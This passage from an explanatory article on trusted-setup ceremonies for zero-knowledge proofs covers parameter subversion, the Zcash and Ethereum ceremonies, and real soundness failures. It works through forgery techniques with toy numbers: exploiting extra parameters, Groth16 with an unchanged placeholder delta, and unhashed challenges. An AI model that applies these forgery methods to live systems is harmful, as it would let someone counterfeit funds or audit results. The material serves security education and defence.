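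Only Bob has direct evidence about his random numbers, his machine and whether he deleted the numbers, and even he could be mistaken. A verifier who does not want to rely on anyone else's word therefore has to contribute to the ceremony.

### If every participant is malicious

Soundness protects the verifier from false claims, and zero knowledge protects the prover's private data. If all the participants collude, soundness fails, but zero knowledge can still hold.

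The standard for Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA, included two public points, P and Q. Anyone who knew the number s for which P = sQ could predict the generator's output. This led Bellare and colleagues to ask which properties a proof system can keep if an attacker chooses its parameters. They proved that a proof system cannot combine zero knowledge with soundness against the person who made the parameters.

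The argument uses the simulator, which makes convincing proofs without a witness. Suppose a system had both properties. We can then take any statement, such as a claimed test score for a secret model, run the simulator to create parameters with a trapdoor, have it prove the statement, and check the proof in the normal way.

- If the statement is true, the check must succeed. Honest proofs of true statements always pass, so a failure would let people tell simulated proofs from honest ones, and the system would not be zero-knowledge.
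- If the statement is false, the check must fail. Otherwise, whoever ran the simulator would have made parameters and used them to prove a false statement, which soundness against the maker forbids.

Anyone could therefore find out, without a prover or a witness, whether the statement was true. For example, a regulator could confirm a secret model's score without help from its developer. Such a system can exist only for statements that the verifier could decide alone, without needing a proof.

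Transparent proof systems avoid the problem because nobody is free to choose their parameters. *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* (Fuchsbauer, 2018) gives the digits of π as an example of such parameters.

Bellare and colleagues also worked out which combinations are possible. They built one system that is sound if the parameters are honest and zero-knowledge even if they are malicious. (Wang and colleagues describe this system as if it also stayed sound with malicious parameters, which the original paper does not show.) Another combination stays sound even if the parameters are malicious, but it offers a weaker kind of privacy called witness indistinguishability. This means that if a statement has two possible witnesses, nobody can tell which one the prover used. That privacy doesn't help when there is only one witness, such as the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. It would also do little for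 a developer who knows only one set of weights that matches a published fingerprint.

Built-in resistance to malicious parameters protects privacy better than a ceremony does. Bellare and colleagues present it as the better protection overall, but their theorem shows that it cannot replace the honest participant if the verifier wants soundness and the prover wants zero knowledge.

### How a prover can protect private data

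Malformed parameters can leak a prover's secrets. Suppose the maker replaces every point in the list with [0], except the one that multiplies a model's thousandth weight. Everything else in the developer's commitment, including any random numbers added to hide the weights, is then multiplied by zero, so the commitment depends on that weight alone. If the weight can take only 256 values, anyone can find it by trying them all. The structure check from the ceremony would expose this list, but only if the developer runs it.

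Fuchsbauer describes a real case in which provers lacked this protection. A payment scheme for Bitcoin let someone sell the solution to a Sudoku puzzle by first proving that an encrypted file contained it. The buyer generated the parameters so that the seller could not forge the proof. Campanelli and three colleagues showed in 2017 that a buyer could learn something about the solution from the proof before paying, by creating malicious parameters. The scheme used a version of Pinocchio, an older proof system, whose parameters did not contain enough information for the seller to check them fully.

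Fuchsbauer showed that adding four group elements to Pinocchio's parameters fixes the problem and that Groth16 needs no change at all. In both cases the prover has to check a set of parameters only once. The proof relies on the assumption that nobody can produce a valid [1], [τ] and [τ²] without knowing τ. If the parameters pass the check, their maker must know the trapdoor and could have used it to simulate proofs without the witness. A real proof looks just like these simulated ones, so the maker learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the statement. (For Groth16, τ alone is not enough to run the simulator, so Fuchsbauer applies the assumption twice to obtain a second secret.)

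Fuchsbauer also argued, without a full formal proof, that Zcash transactions would stay anonymous even if everyone in its first ceremony had been malicious, as long as users checked the parameters. Bowe and colleagues, who designed that ceremony's protocol, proved a similar result without the assumption about knowledge of τ, though with a weaker bound on how far simulated proofs might differ from real ones. Kohlweiss and colleagues proved zero knowledge for the later two-phase protocol without requiring any honest updates.

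The prover therefore doesn't need to trust any participants, but the verifier needs to trust at least one. So a single verifier can do without a ceremony, as in the spam-prevention design described earlier. A ceremony is useful when several verifiers who distrust one another want to rely on the same proof.

### What a later contribution repairs

With an updatable system such as PLONK, a sceptic can join after the ceremony has ended. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol colluded and know that τ = 16. Dana, who distrusts them, draws the secret 3, updates (16, 54) to (48, 82) and deletes the 3. The three colluders know that the new τ is 16 times Dana's secret, but they cannot calculate it without that secret. Dana can now rely on every proof made with the new list, provided her own machine was secure.

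Dana's contribution does not automatically reassure anyone else. Erik, another sceptic, can either trust her or add a contribution of his own. If he adds one, he should start from her list, because if he updates the old list separately, the prover will have to make one proof for Dana and another for him.

Proofs accepted before the update remain open to doubt. The prover can remove the doubt by proving the old statements again with the new parameters, but only if the witness still exists. For a claim about how a model was trained, the developer would need to have kept the private records behind the original proof.

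Replacing the parameters doesn't repair KZG commitments made under the old ones. The polynomials X² + 3 and X² + 72X + 63 both had the commitment 57 under the old list, but their commitments under Dana's list are 85 and 66. A developer who knew the old τ could have published 57 before an audit, waited for the auditor to choose the tests, and then presented either 85 or 66 as the new commitment to the same model. The new parameters prevent further switching, but the auditor still can't tell from them which polynomial the developer had at the start. A fingerprint made with an ordinary hash function avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on τ.

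Groth16's circuit-specific parameters do not change when somebody updates the list from which they came, so using Dana's list would mean repeating the second phase. Dana could instead add a secret to the existing second phase, by changing δ. That would protect her if everyone in the second phase had colluded, but not if everyone in the first phase had. In that case the colluders know α, and they can satisfy the verification equation, AB = αβ + S + Cδ, by choosing

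A = αβ + S + δ, B = 1, C = 1.

They can compute [A] by multiplying [β] by α and adding [S] and [δ], since they have all of these values. The forgery works for any statement, and it still works after Dana's update because it requires only [δ], not δ itself.

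## How have real ceremonies been run, and how independent were the participants?

Zcash held an early ceremony, perhaps the first, on 22 and 23 October 2016, when six people created the parameters for Sprout, the first version of the currency. Later ceremonies admitted dozens of people, and one for Ethereum received more than 140,000 contributions. Outsiders who rely on such parameters have to judge whether a single attacker or mistake could have affected every participant.

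### Six people with new laptops

Zooko Wilcox, who led Electric Coin Company, the company behind Zcash, chose himself and five people he trusted as participants. Each participant used a new computer and removed its wireless hardware before first switching it on. This computer, the compute node, was never connected to a network. A second computer received the other participants' messages and burned them onto a disc, which the participant carried to the compute node by hand. Nobody could overwrite the discs, so an intruder who took over the compute node could not have erased the record of what went into it. The company also published a chain of hashes of all the messages and time-stamped it in the Bitcoin blockchain. It kept the date, the participants and the source code secret until the ceremony ended.

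Wilcox gave three participants false names so that an eavesdropper would not know whom to attack. One was Derek Hinch of NCC Group, a security firm that the company had secretly hired to operate a compute node and look for signs of intrusion. Another was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had voiced doubts about the ceremony. The third was still anonymous when the company published its account, but Wang and colleagues list the whistleblower Edward Snowden among the participants. Andrew Miller, a technical adviser to Zcash, and Peter Van Valkenburgh took part under their own names. Three of the six participants (Wilcox, Miller and Hinch) had working ties to the company.

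Todd rented a car and drove around British Columbia with the compute node running in a box lined with aluminium foil. He reasoned that anyone who wanted to pick up its electromagnetic emissions would have to follow him, and he hoped to catch them on camera. His machine computed in three rounds of about 30, 90 and 15 minutes, with hours of waiting in between. The next day he took it apart and blackened the electronics with a propane torch. Fortune (2017) describes a barbecue at which Wilcox's crew used a crowbar and a hammer. Todd had argued that some participants should keep their machines, because destroying a computer also destroys any evidence of a break-in. He preferred to keep the machines that an attacker was most likely to have reached.

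### Sapling opens the door

For Sapling, the next version of Zcash, the company used the two-phase protocol that lets people arrive, contribute and leave. In *Powers of Tau Ceremony Proposal*, Bowe (2017) offered to schedule almost anyone he had time for, with some preference for reputable people. The first phase ran from November 2017 to April 2018 and produced parameters for circuits with up to 2²¹ multiplications. In *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony*, Bowe and Davies (2018) count 87 contributions. The second phase ran from May to August 2018. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* reports "over 90" contributions, and Wang and colleagues list 91. A Groth16 setup needs an honest participant in each phase, so adding the two figures would be misleading.

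Participants chose their own precautions. Miller and Ryan Pierce took radioactive material up in a plane and used it to seed a random number generator. Many participants destroyed their hardware afterwards. Electric Coin Company's *Announcing the Sapling MPC* placed no restrictions on what participants could do during their turn in the second phase.

A carefully prepared contribution could still be unusable. In *Powers of Tau Operational Writeup*, Grigg describes taking part in the first phase from his grandmother's farm, where granite walls block radio signals, with his laptop inside a metal filing cabinet. He ran the calculation twice, using two random phrases generated with dice. He rolled another die to choose which result to submit, and published the phrase for the other so that anyone could repeat that run and check the software. The test failed because the program also used random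 numbers from the operating system, which Grigg had not known. He then learned that his submitted file was corrupt. One of its points was not on the curve, so the final chain left out his contribution. He could not tell whether the USB drive had garbled the file or somebody had tampered with his machine.

### A day's work or three minutes

Perpetual Powers of Tau began in 2019 and has no planned end, and Ethereum's website still describes it as ongoing. Its list contains more than 530 million powers, enough for circuits with 2²⁸ (about 268 million) constraints. Each participant downloads 97 GB, computes for almost a day on a fast machine, and uploads 49 GB. Wang and colleagues report 80 contributions in one passage and 77 in another.

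*Retrospective*, by Privacy & Scaling Explorations (PSE), the team that runs the ceremony, describes how much time and expertise each project used to need for its own setup. A project can now take the latest list from Perpetual Powers of Tau, add a random beacon and run only the second phase itself. PSE's *Perpetual Powers of Tau Project* (2023) argues that the continuing contributions improve security over time, but they do so only for projects that start from a later list. In the table that Wang and colleagues compiled, 16 projects start from the 54th contribution, so they gain no security from later contributions, and all 16 would fail if the first 54 contributors all colluded.

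Ethereum's KZG ceremony had the opposite design, with a short list of parameters and a very large number of participants. It ran for 208 days, from 13 January to 8 August 2023. People could contribute through a web page after signing in with an Ethereum address or an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Ethereum Foundation reports 141,416 contributions and a full transcript of 242 MB, a small fraction of what one participant in Perpetual Powers of Tau has to download.

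The Foundation also closed the ceremony to the public for two weeks in April to make room for 14 special contributions with unusual sources of randomness, including a satellite, a chemical explosion and a dog's dinner. These contributions were also meant to add security, because people who work on isolated machines, write their own software and document the process under their real names are harder to compromise in the same way as everyone else.

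| Ceremony | Dates | Contributions | Data per participant | Time per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprout | 22–23 October 2016 | 6 | 7 GB | 2 days, including about 2¼ hours of computing on Todd's laptop |
| Sapling, first phase | November 2017 – April 2018 | 87 | 1.1 GB | 2.5 hours |
| Sapling, second phase | May – August 2018 | 91 | 741 MB | 40 minutes |
| Perpetual Powers of Tau | since 2019 | about 80 | 97 GB down, 49 GB up | about 24 hours |
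| Ethereum KZG | January – August 2023 | 141,416 | 7.2 MB | 3 minutes |

Most of the data and time figures come from Wang and colleagues. Their text contrasts six days for Sprout with 2.5 hours for Sapling, but this compares the whole Sprout ceremony with one participant's share of Sapling. Their table gives two days for Sprout, which agrees with Todd's account. Sapling's two phases took about eight months. The 2.5 hours may include file transfers. Bowe's instructions for the software, published in *Powers of Tau* under the name ebfull, estimate about an hour of computing, and Grigg needed 40 minutes. Grigg also spent several hours downloading the file over a slow rural connection and about twice as long uploading the result.

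### What usually happens

These four ceremonies are among the best documented. To find others, Wang and colleagues searched Google for "trusted setup ceremony", went through all 18 pages of results, and used the Internet Archive to recover pages that had disappeared. This kind of search misses ceremonies whose organisers published little or nothing, so practice as a whole is probably worse than the survey suggests. Since 2022, the DefinitelySetup project has collected details of new ceremonies.

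The survey proposes five properties that an ideal ceremony would have:

- **Available:** it runs long enough for everyone to contribute, and an attacker cannot shut it down.
- **Decentralised:** it does not rely on a central coordinator.
- **Open:** anyone interested can join.
- **Persistent:** the records remain accessible for later checks or additions.
- **Transparent:** the organisers document the procedures, data formats and identities well enough for outsiders to write their own software.

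Wang and colleagues found that none of the ceremonies had all five properties. Decentralisation was the one most often missing, since nearly every ceremony had a coordinator. They do not publish a score for each ceremony on each property, so readers can't check the finding case by case. They also found that many projects documented the process too poorly for anyone to write independent software, so participants had to run the organisers' code.

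The survey's table marks 15 of its 39 entries as lacking a full set of publicly accessible transcripts. Ten of those carry an asterisk that the table does not explain, and one of the ten is Perpetual Powers of Tau, so some of the material may still exist. The other five, including three from the blockchain project Aleo and one from Celo, have no asterisk. Without the transcript, an outsider can't confirm that the participants' contributions went into the final parameters, and an honest participant can no longer prove that they were honest.

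Participation was also often low, with twelve entries listing fewer than 20 contributions. DeGate, a trading platform, had five people in its second phase, each of whom had to handle 370 GB of data for about 14 hours. Large circuits make it harder to recruit the many participants who are supposed to make a ceremony safe.

### One disc for everyone

Todd's main objection to the Sprout ceremony was that all six participants started their compute nodes from identical discs, and when he wrote his account he knew of no independent audit of the process that had produced them. He wrote that until somebody did one, the ceremony was "a bunch of crypto hocus pocus that means nothing". His objection applied even if all six participants were honest.

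If somebody had altered the program on the disc to take its "random" secrets from a list they had prepared, isolating the machines would not have helped, because the attacker would have known all six secrets without getting any data out. The altered program could also have ignored the random text it asked participants to type. Every contribution would still have passed the public checks.

Todd described the disc's contents in a later talk, *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*. It held a complete Linux system, including hundreds of megabytes of prebuilt programs that nobody could realistically inspect. The team had also used a version of the Rust compiler released only the day before. Outsiders could in principle have checked the disc by rebuilding it from the source code and comparing the two, but the build script contained a broken link and used the latest stable compiler instead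 of a fixed version, so its output would change with every new release. Todd concluded that the six machines were "essentially one party", and suggested that he might prefer a setup by one person who openly asks for trust.

Todd was right that the ceremony gave no protection against a malicious or faulty disc, but his criticism goes too far in one respect. Six people using the same software still protect against an attacker who bribes one of them or breaks into one machine, while a single person does not.

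Wang and colleagues cite NCC Group's audit of the Sprout code as good practice and describe the firm as a third party, but NCC Group had also been paid to operate one of the six compute nodes. An audit of source code addresses only part of Todd's objection, because somebody also has to show that the programs on the disc came from that source.

Later ceremonies dealt with more of the problem. When Grigg contributed to Sapling, he compiled the program on two computers and got identical files, so he could at least confirm that his copy matched the published code. He still worried about hidden flaws in the compiler and in the other software the program used. Filippo Valsorda wrote a separate version in a different programming language, Go, and Bowe and Davies report that several participants used it. A developer known as Devrandom prepared a more trustworthy environment for compiling the original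 version.

The company also paid for outside reviews. NCC Group's *Zcash Overwinter Consensus and Sapling Cryptography Review* (2019) examined the code for Sapling's cryptography, and Bottinelli adds that the firm audited parts of the ceremony. Electric Coin Company's *Reinforcing the Security of the Sapling MPC* announced that Mary Maller, a cryptographer the company had hired as an auditor, had written an independent security proof for the protocol. Such a proof rules out certain mathematical mistakes but cannot detect a backdoor in a participant's compiler.

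The security firm SECBIT audited the specification and implementation of the Ethereum ceremony, and another firm, Sigma Prime, audited the program that coordinated the contributions. The Ethereum Foundation lists ten programs that participants could use, two of which are versions of the same web interface. The ten programs use five different libraries for elliptic-curve arithmetic. Four of the seven command-line programs use the same library, blst, so a serious flaw in it would have affected all four, even though different people wrote them in different languages. The Foundation's list does not include usage figures, and a program adds little protection if few people use it.

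Bowe argued in 2017 that a small amount of code and a simple process give auditors a better chance of finding bugs, and he promised not to change his program during the ceremony unless he had to. But Bottinelli recommends several implementations, as do Wang and colleagues. Careful auditing makes a flaw in the main program less likely, and a second program limits the damage if the auditors miss one.

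### Does a bigger crowd make a ceremony safer?

Bowe and Davies argue that an attacker cannot realistically compromise every participant when there are many and they are diverse and reputable. Suppose, pessimistically, that an attacker has a 90% chance of compromising each participant, independently of the others. The chance of compromising all n participants is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.53 for Sprout's six and about 0.0001 for the 87 in Sapling's first phase.

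Now add a 1% chance that everyone shares a flaw that exposes all their secrets. The total risk becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Participants | Independent failures only | With a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 44 | 0.97% | 1.96% |
| 87 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 141,416 | practically zero | 1.00% |

With about 44 or more participants, the shared flaw is the greater danger, and recruiting more people who use the same software does not reduce it. Halving the chance of a shared flaw would help an 87-person ceremony far more than adding a hundred thousand contributors. Both percentages are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured how often participants fail or how often they fail together.

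A second program helps much only if enough participants use it. Suppose the second program also has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, independent of any flaw in the first. If five of the 87 participants use it, the total risk falls only from 1.01% to about 0.6%, because an attacker who benefits from a flaw in the main program still has a good chance of compromising those five by other means. The risk falls to about 0.14% with 20 users and about 0.04% with 43.

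The figure of 141,416 contributions to Ethereum's ceremony overstates the number of people who took part. The Ethereum Foundation required addresses to have a history of transactions, at one point as many as 128, but found that single entities had still contributed many times through linked addresses. Repeat contributions can't weaken the parameters, but they shouldn't count as additional independent people. Even if only one contribution in a hundred had come from a different person, that would leave about 1,400 people, and the risk that all of them failed independently would still be negligible. The ceremony's safety depends much more on how many participants relied on the same web page. The Foundation gave a possible failure of that page's random number generation as a reason for the special contributions.

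Shared hardware creates the same difficulty. Todd picked a shop at random and paid cash so that nobody could tamper with his laptop in advance. But Wilcox had told him to get a fast Intel i7 processor, and he also needed a DVD burner, which few new laptops still had, so he had little choice. Buying at random protects against an attacker who alters one particular machine, but not against a flaw in every processor of that type. Sapling's participants used a wider range of machines, and Grigg took a laptop with a chip from AMD, Intel's main competitor, partly because of this risk.

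### Who decides who takes part?

Independent people can't make a ceremony much safer if the organiser can keep them out. Wilcox chose the other five participants in the Sprout ceremony solely because he trusted them personally, and he acknowledged that people who did not know them as he did might want additional safeguards. In Sapling's first phase, Bowe scheduled the participants until Jason Davies, a member of the Zcash community, took over. Bowe had also co-designed the protocol, written the software and worked for the company that needed the parameters.

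Public records limit what such a coordinator can do. Bowe pointed out that anyone could check his work against the transcript, and participants could look for the hash of their own contribution in it. But a transcript cannot show whose requests to join went unanswered. Bowe and Davies encouraged people to ask to participate by posting to a public mailing list, where others could have seen a refusal, but also let them contact the coordinator privately.

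Ethereum automated admission to its ceremony, but the organisers kept control over it. They changed the required number of transactions several times, and their software blocked accounts that tried to connect too often. It also blocked some honest people, so the organisers cleared the blacklist four times. Wang and colleagues consider the coordinator the main weakness of Perpetual Powers of Tau, because one person both orders and verifies the contributions. They also worry that a coordinator could bias the random beacon at the end. A biased beacon would not reveal the secret if at least one participant was honest, so the choice of participants matters more than the beacon. Anyone who distrusts the coordinator's choice has to join the ceremony themselves, which requires the coordinator's approval.

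## What has gone wrong in systems that relied on a setup?

The documented failures have come from mistakes in papers, deployments, programs and verifiers, not from participants who kept secrets they should have destroyed. In almost every case, the mistake let a forger satisfy the verification equation without the trapdoor, so adding more honest participants would not have helped.

### Extra numbers in the Sprout parameters

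Sprout, the first version of Zcash, used BCTV14, a proof system published in 2014 that is a faster variant of Pinocchio. The published instructions for generating the parameters produced some hidden numbers that honest provers never use. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at Electric Coin Company, realised that a dishonest prover could use these numbers to forge proofs without knowing any of the ceremony's secrets.

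In simplified form, the verifier calculates a hidden number P from the public values, such as a claimed test score, and the prover supplies a hidden number A made from the private ones, such as a model's weights. The main equations depend only on the sum P + A, so a prover could claim different public values and adjust A to keep the sum the same. To prevent this, the verifier also requires kA, where k is one of the ceremony's secrets. The parameters include k times the number attached to each private value, so an honest prover can calculate kA. They should not include k times the numbers attached to the public values, because a forger needs those to adjust kA along with A. The BCTV14 instructions mistakenly included these extra numbers.

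*The infinite inflation glitch*, a write-up from the research group Vac, works through the full equations. A reduced version, small enough for a table, again uses arithmetic that wraps around at 101, with k = 9 and 6 as the number attached to the only public value. The extra element is then [9 · 6] = [54].

| | Honest proof | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|
| Public value | 2 | 5 |
| Public part, P | 2 · 6 = 12 | 5 · 6 = 30 |
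| Private part, A | 30 | 30 − 3 · 6 = 12 |
| Sum, P + A | 42 | 42 |
| Check value, kA | 9 · 30 = 68 | 68 − 3 · 54 = 7 |

The forged check value is correct, since 9 · 12 = 108 = 7. The forger never learns k and only adds and subtracts published points. Gabizon (2019) states in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that a valid proof for some public input is enough to make one for any public input. A Zcash user could have used an honest transaction to create counterfeit money. In an audit, a developer could turn a genuine proof of a poor score into a false proof of an excellent one.

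The ceremony protocol followed the paper, so the six Sprout participants computed the extra numbers. Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019) explains that users never downloaded them, because the parameter file format happened to leave them out. But the public transcript included them, so anyone with a copy could forge proofs. Adding more honest participants would not have helped, because they would have followed the same instructions and updated the same numbers.

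A security proof written specifically for BCTV14 might have exposed the error, but the system had none and relied mainly on its similarity to Pinocchio. The company's own cryptographers missed the error when they tried to write a proof, and so did Bryan Parno of Microsoft Research, who found a different mistake in the paper in 2015. Fuchsbauer's modified version of Pinocchio, which protects provers against malicious parameters, also inherited the flaw and so did not protect verifiers. Gabizon later proved BCTV14 secure in an idealised model, provided that the parameters omit the extra elements and the circuit satisfies a certain algebraic condition.

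### Eleven months of secrecy

Gabizon found the flaw on 1 March 2018, the night before he was due to present the Sprout ceremony's protocol at a conference. He told Bowe, who confirmed it, and the two of them told Wilcox. Nathan Wilcox, the company's chief technology officer, then removed the transcript from public view. The company's cover story was that somebody had deleted it by accident, and Vac's write-up still repeats this.

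Gabizon proposed an emergency upgrade with new parameters. Bowe preferred to hide the repair inside Sapling by moving the old Sprout transactions to Groth16 as well, and the team agreed. Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018. On 13 November the company warned two other affected cryptocurrencies, Horizen and Komodo, without telling them what the flaw was. Five days later Bowe republished the transcript, which he had rebuilt from the participants' DVDs. The company told the public about the flaw on 5 February 2019.

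For almost eight months, four people at one company knew how to forge proofs that everyone else would accept, and outsiders could not get the transcript they needed to check the ceremony. Secrecy was probably safest for Zcash's users. Publishing a transcript is normally a safeguard, but it can be dangerous if the specification is wrong.

Electric Coin Company believes that nobody exploited the flaw, partly because few people had the skill to find it and few had downloaded the transcript. The company searched the blockchain for a trace that an attack might have left and found nothing. It also monitored the total held in Sprout's private pool, which would fall below zero if people withdrew more than they had deposited. That test is weak because a careful forger could have withdrawn less than honest users had left in the pool. Exploitation seems unlikely, but this evidence can't rule it out.

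### Two verifiers that skipped the second phase

In early 2026 outsiders drained two small blockchain applications, Veil Cash and Foom, whose developers had left out the last step of the Groth16 setup. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes these as the first known exploits against live circuits of this kind. Both projects used snarkjs, a popular tool that starts the second phase with δ = 1 as a placeholder. At least one person is supposed to replace that value by contributing to the phase, but nobody had done so for either project's verifier.

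Written out in full, the Groth16 verification equation contains another constant, γ, which multiplies the public part S:

AB = αβ + Sγ + Cδ.

(The earlier version of the equation lacked γ because ceremonies set it to 1.) If γ and δ are equal, the last two terms merge:

AB = αβ + (S + C)γ.

A forger can now set A = α and B = β, as colluding second-phase participants could, and choose C = −S, which makes the bracket zero. The colluding participants would need to know δ, but this forger needs no secret and would succeed even if nobody knew the shared value of γ and δ. After a genuine contribution, the forger would need C = −Sγ/δ, which nobody can compute without the contributor's secret.

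Veil Cash let people deposit 0.1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, into a common pool and withdraw it later by proving that they had made some deposit. An attacker used invented serial numbers to make 29 withdrawals in a single transaction, taking 2.9 ETH. Foom, a lottery that ran on the Base and Ethereum blockchains, lost 99.97% of its tokens on Base to ten forged proofs and 99.99% on Ethereum to thirty. zkSecurity attributes both drains to white-hat hackers, who took the money before a thief could.

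The published losses differ partly because people counted different things. For Veil Cash, zkSecurity gives 5 ETH in its summary but 2.9 ETH in its detailed account. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* reports that the attacker took 2.9 of about 4.5 ETH and later returned it, and that a security firm rescued the rest. The larger figure therefore probably covers everything at risk. For Foom, zkSecurity gives both $1.4 million and $1.5 million. QuillAudits (2026) counts about $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base and treats it all as stolen. Rekt reports a later total of $2.26 million, of which the rescuers secured $1.84 million.

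In this case, one contributor to the second phase would have been enough. Even if that contributor had been dishonest and kept the secret, only they could have forged proofs, instead of anyone. More participants in the first phase would not have helped, even if all of them were honest.

The error was also easy to see, because the two equal constants were next to each other in a public file. After the exploits, the firm Dedaub searched many blockchains for verifiers with the same defect and found none with significant recent activity or funds. zkSecurity concedes that it could have audited such a project and missed the problem, since clients often don't show auditors how they deploy their code.

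### A valid proof about a faulty program

In April 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits produced a false result that Google's verification software accepted. Google had published zero-knowledge proofs that it had an efficient quantum circuit for one step of an attack on elliptic curves, without revealing the circuit. (A circuit here is a sequence of operations on quantum bits, not a set of constraints for a proof system.) Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the firm obtained an apparently better circuit.

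Google wrote an ordinary program that reads a secret circuit, simulates it on 9,024 random inputs, and stops with an error if any answer is wrong. It also counts the circuit's operations, qubits, and Toffoli gates, which are especially resource-intensive on quantum hardware. Google ran the program in SP1, a zkVM, to prove that it had finished successfully and that the counts stayed within stated limits. Anyone could run the same program on a different secret circuit, so Trail of Bits looked for circuits that the program would mishandle.

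The simulator did not check that each operation in the input had a valid type number. Its compiled code used this number as an index into two tables in turn, the first holding addresses of the code that counts each gate and the second holding addresses of the code that carries it out. Trail of Bits chose type numbers so large that the first lookup ran past the end of its table and into the second, so the simulator carried out Toffoli gates without counting them.

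The program also didn't check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits. Using the same qubit for both inputs and the output of a Toffoli gate resets it to zero. A real quantum circuit can't do this, because the gate has to be reversible. The missing check let Trail of Bits build the calculation from ordinary logic gates and ignore the main difficulty of quantum programming. The resulting proof reported fewer operations and qubits than either of Google's circuits. It also reported no Toffoli gates, although the simulation had performed almost six million.

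The proof system worked correctly. A zkVM proves only that some secret input makes a program produce a given output, and such an input did exist. The false claim was that this output implied an efficient quantum circuit. Zero knowledge hid the invalid type numbers that would have revealed the trick. The final Groth16 proof depended on a trusted setup, but no number of honest participants in that setup would have changed the result. Google has corrected the program, and its scientific claims stand.

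The verifier of a zkVM proof about training would face the same kind of attack, because the developer would supply the private weights and data and could search for inputs that the program mishandles. Publishing the program makes it easier for others to find such flaws first. Trail of Bits says it found the flaws in Google's code only because Google had released the code and documented it well.

Hand-written circuits can contain equivalent mistakes. Orchard, a private pool that Zcash added in May 2022, needs no trusted setup, but its circuit did not properly constrain part of an elliptic-curve multiplication, so a prover could supply false values. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026, with the help of an AI model released the day before, and wrote a program that created unlimited counterfeit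 coins on a private test network. They consider earlier exploitation unlikely, partly because the flaw had escaped expert scrutiny for years. Electric Coin Company made the same argument about Sprout in 2019. The argument is weaker if the attacker is a government agency that employs many cryptographers, and AI tools weaken it further. Cryptography alone can't show whether anyone exploited the flaw before then, and the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, likewise writes that there is no way to know.

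Zcash could at least contain the damage. In July 2026 its developers opened a replacement pool. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* explains that Orchard now accepts no new funds and that a rule called a turnstile stops total withdrawals from exceeding recorded deposits. Counterfeit coins therefore can't inflate the overall supply, though honest holders might find the pool empty. The turnstile depends on a total that people can count from outside the pool, and a claim about how somebody trained a model has no such total.

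### Verifiers that accept too much

A verifier program can also fail to perform the checks that make a proof system sound. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes this failure in six systems, most of them zkVMs. One of the six, Nexus, uses STARKs, which don't need a trusted setup.

All six mishandled the random challenges a prover must answer. The prover computes these by hashing everything sent so far, as in Bob's proof that he knew his secret. This is safe only if the hash covers every value the challenges are supposed to test. In Nexus, each component of the virtual machine, such as its memory, produces a total, and these totals must cancel out. The verifier used the totals in its final equation but left them out of the hash.

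Suppose a proof contains two totals, s and t, that must satisfy s + t = 0 and 10s + 3t = 35, where 10 and 3 are the challenges. A cheating prover who sees the challenges before choosing the totals can solve the equations and submit s = 5 and t = −5, while one who has to choose first would almost certainly fail. The real equations are longer, but those in Nexus are also linear and easy to solve. As an exercise, OtterSec asked readers to use this method to "prove" that they had a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

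The Nexus developers fixed the fault in October 2025, within a week of hearing about it, and the repair in each system took only a line or two of code. OtterSec blames academic papers that describe only a live exchange with the verifier and leave the hashing to programmers. It also blames modular software in which each team assumes that another has hashed a value. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because they use honest provers. Such errors have continued to appear in transparent systems. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Triton-Vm package* (2026) records that the verifier of Triton VM, another STARK-based system, drew its random challenges incorrectly, so a malicious prover could get arbitrary statements accepted.

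A system with a setup can also fail because of an error in its verifier. Dusk, a private cryptocurrency, uses PLONK with KZG commitments, so every value that the prover reports about a committed polynomial should come with an opening. Sheoran and Wik found in *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* that the verifier accepted four such values without openings. A forger could set three of them to zero and find the fourth with a single division, much as someone who knows τ forges an opening. On a local test network, Sheoran and Wik created 2,000 coins from nothing. Dusk corrected the verifier in February 2026, after audits of the proof software, the transaction system and the network's nodes had all missed the error.

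Sometimes the software doesn't check the proof at all. Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues (2026) report in *Security Disclosure* that from July 2020 zcashd, one of Zcash's two main programs, skipped Sprout proofs when it processed new blocks. A change meant to save time had marked each block as checked before the proofs were checked. A dishonest miner could have stolen from the roughly 25,000 coins still in the old Sprout pool. People can establish that nobody did, because any invalid proof would still be on the blockchain and a correct program would reject it. Rechecking would not reveal proofs forged using the 2018 flaw, because they would pass every time.

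Zcash's other program, Zebra, had always checked these proofs, so from 2023 onwards an attack would have split the network in two, and everyone would have noticed. This second, independently written verifier gave protection that adding participants to the ceremony could not have given.

The Liquid theft of September 2026 supports the same conclusion on a much larger scale. Liquid is a network that issues tokens backed by bitcoin, and 11 of its 15 appointed signers must approve any withdrawal of that bitcoin. Liquid hides transaction amounts and uses range proofs, which need no trapdoor, to show that none is negative. CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* (2026) traces the theft to a cache of earlier verification results in which two different inputs could share an entry. The attacker had a valid proof checked, reused its result for an invalid one, and created about 3,998.5 tokens worth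 $318.7 million, which they exchanged for real bitcoin.

None of the signers had lost a key, and apart from the bug they all did their job. Narula (2026), in *liquid hack*, argues that even 100,000 signers would not have made a meaningful difference, but notes that some computers were running older software without the bug and rejected the fraudulent block. The attackers had returned about 3,400 bitcoin by the following day.

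### Has anyone colluded?

There is no known case of ceremony participants pooling their secrets, or of an attacker collecting all of them. This is some evidence that ceremonies work, because several protected large sums of money for years, and a group with the trapdoor could have stolen a great deal.

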